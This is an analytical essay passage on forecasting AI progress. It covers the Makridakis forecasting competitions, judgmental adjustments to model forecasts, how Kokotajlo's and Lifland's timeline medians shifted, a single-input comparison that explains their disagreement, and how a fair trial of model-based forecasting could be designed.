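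A model can also be too elaborate. In the competitions run by Spyros Makridakis, forecasters predict thousands of business and economic series, and the organisers score the forecasts against held-back data. In the third competition, with 3,003 series, complex methods did not generally beat simple ones. The winner of the fourth, with 100,000 series, combined a standard statistical method with a neural network and was nearly 10% more accurate than a simple benchmark. All six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than that benchmark. Machine learning won the fifth, which used Walmart's sales. In a 2015 review of 32 papers, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found that complexity increased errors by 27% on average in the 25 papers that gave figures.

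Complex methods did best in these competitions when they could learn from many related series. AI forecasters have one short series, which favours a simple model. But METR's simple trend, with a doubling time of seven months, proved too slow, and no simple trend can show what happens once AI speeds up its own development. A sensible compromise is to publish a simple extrapolation beside the complex forecast and explain why they differ.

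Most forecasters adjust a model's output before using it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) draws lessons about these adjustments from four companies. In 2009, Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could change the computer's sales forecasts. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was more likely to improve it than raising it, apparently because staff were too optimistic about sales.

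These staff learned the actual sales within weeks or months and could see whether their changes had helped. AI forecasters get no such feedback on their main forecasts, but they could still follow the advice to adjust only when they have a substantial reason.

### Two forecasters and their models

The date for the superhuman coder in AI 2027's model was December 2028, but in April 2025 Lifland forecast 2030 because the model might have errors or leave something out. In December 2025 and again in August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to right.

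Nobody had built a superhuman coder, so that verdict relied on a newer model. It looked doubtful three months later, in November, when Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, to 2027. If he is right this time, the faulty model's forecast of December 2028 for the coder was more accurate than its author's correction.

The AI Futures Project has published both forecasters' past medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

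| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Many of these changes came from the models. Early versions of AI 2027's model gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, which helped move his median to 2032. Corrections to the model, including a bug fix, and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down partly reversed this change, moving his median to 2033. Early results from the next model then moved it to 2035. The gap between the two forecasters also shrank from eleven years to three by April 2025, but people who share a model can converge on a wrong answer.

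Kokotajlo relied on the model more heavily. In December 2025 he mostly followed it, although he felt that events would resemble AI 2027 with a delay of a year or two. In April 2026 he moved his dates earlier, partly because of new data and partly because he lowered the required time horizon after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so his intuition still influenced the result through one of the model's inputs. In August he accepted the model's date for the Automated Coder but moved it one month earlier. Small changes of this kind often did harm in the supply-chain study.

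His intuition from December 2025 looks better than the median he published then, judging by the November evidence. But these are two people's forecasts of events that haven't happened, so they can't show whether models or intuitions do better in general.

### Finding the source of a disagreement

There is stronger evidence that models make reasoning easier to inspect. In April 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about the Automated Coder. Lifland answered by changing Kokotajlo's inputs to his own, one at a time.

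| Inputs | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| All of Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| Change the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 | October 2028 |
| Also change the required 80% horizon from 1 year to 125 years | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

Two of the model's 33 inputs explain nearly the whole gap. Lifland then traced the difference in required horizons to two questions: how reliable an AI has to be before it can replace programmers, and how to measure the length of a task that many people do in parallel. Two people who compared only their answers, "2028" and "late 2029", might never have reached these questions.

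The model did not resolve these questions, though. Lifland wrote that he didn't fully understand one of Kokotajlo's reasons for a short horizon, and that they still disagreed mostly because their intuitions about coding agents differed. A model can also contain an assumption that nobody has noticed, as AI 2027's model did about diminishing returns to software research.

Lifland's comparison used single median inputs and no random draws, so a forecaster could offer most of the same transparency without a simulation by publishing a short formula and a list of reasons.

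### Acting on a weak model

Some people have responded to forecasts of early AI by changing careers, saving more, or putting off buying a house, doing a PhD or having children. titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but objects to basing life decisions on them. titotal expects precise yearly forecasts to make people overconfident and recommends plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and won't do serious damage if the forecast is wrong.

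Critics of this advice reply that people have to decide anyway. Someone who keeps their job and ignores AI is also relying on a forecast, usually one they have never written down. Waiting for a better model is also risky, because if AI is coming soon, there may not be time to build one. Robust plans may also be hard to find. A policy specialist who expects powerful AI in three years might go to work for the current government now, while one who expects it in thirty might spend a decade gaining expertise. Doing half of each could be a poor plan in both cases.

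Each side is partly right in the earlier example of a funder protecting people from an AI accident. The quick project is robust because it saves 40% of those at risk no matter when AI arrives. The thorough project saves everyone if AI arrives late and no one otherwise, so it saves more people on average only if the chance of a late arrival is above 40%. When the chance is above 40%, a funder who picks the quick project to avoid relying on forecasts saves fewer people on average.

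But the funder doesn't need an accurate date. If a model puts the chance of a late arrival at 80% and could be off by 20 percentage points, the thorough project is still the right choice. If the model gives 45%, the same error could reverse the decision, though the wrong choice would mean losing at most 15% of those at risk. A weak model is most useful when its estimate is far from the point where the decision changes. titotal's advice is strongest when a wrong choice can't be undone, or when a robust plan costs little.

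The critics' argument shows only that people need some forecast, which could be an informed guess. Someone who thinks early AI is possible can reasonably save more money without running a simulation. The AI Futures Project argues that a model makes its reasoning explicit, shows which arguments matter most, and can be updated with new data. The comparison between Kokotajlo and Lifland supports the first two points, but readers get these two benefits only if they examine the assumptions and not just the published date. Kokotajlo himself thinks a detailed model is appropriate only after a forecaster has asked simpler questions, such as whether the technology is possible and whether serious experts expect it.

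### What a fair trial would measure

A fair trial would randomly assign forecasters to work with or without a model, and give both groups the same evidence and time. Those without a model should still write down their reasons, or it would be unclear whether any benefit came from modelling or from thinking carefully. The questions would cover outcomes that people can check within a year, such as AI companies' revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons.

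The model group would record a direct guess, then the model's output, then a final forecast. Comparing the three would show whether the model improved on the guess and whether the final forecast improved on the model. The organisers would score each forecast's range as well as its median, and compare everyone's forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the trend.

Such a trial would have to be large. If using a model cuts errors by 10%, and forecasters' average errors typically differ from one another by 30%, the trial needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It also needs many questions, because one surprise can affect everyone's score on a question.

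To test inspectability, the organisers could plant mistakes in both the models and the written arguments, then count the mistakes that outside reviewers find in a day. They could also ask readers to predict how a new measurement would change a forecaster's date. To test decisions, they could give some officials model-based forecasts and others written ones, then have them divide a budget between projects whose value depends on the next year's AI progress. The officials' results might not match the forecasters' scores, because a more accurate forecast improves a decision only if it changes what someone does.
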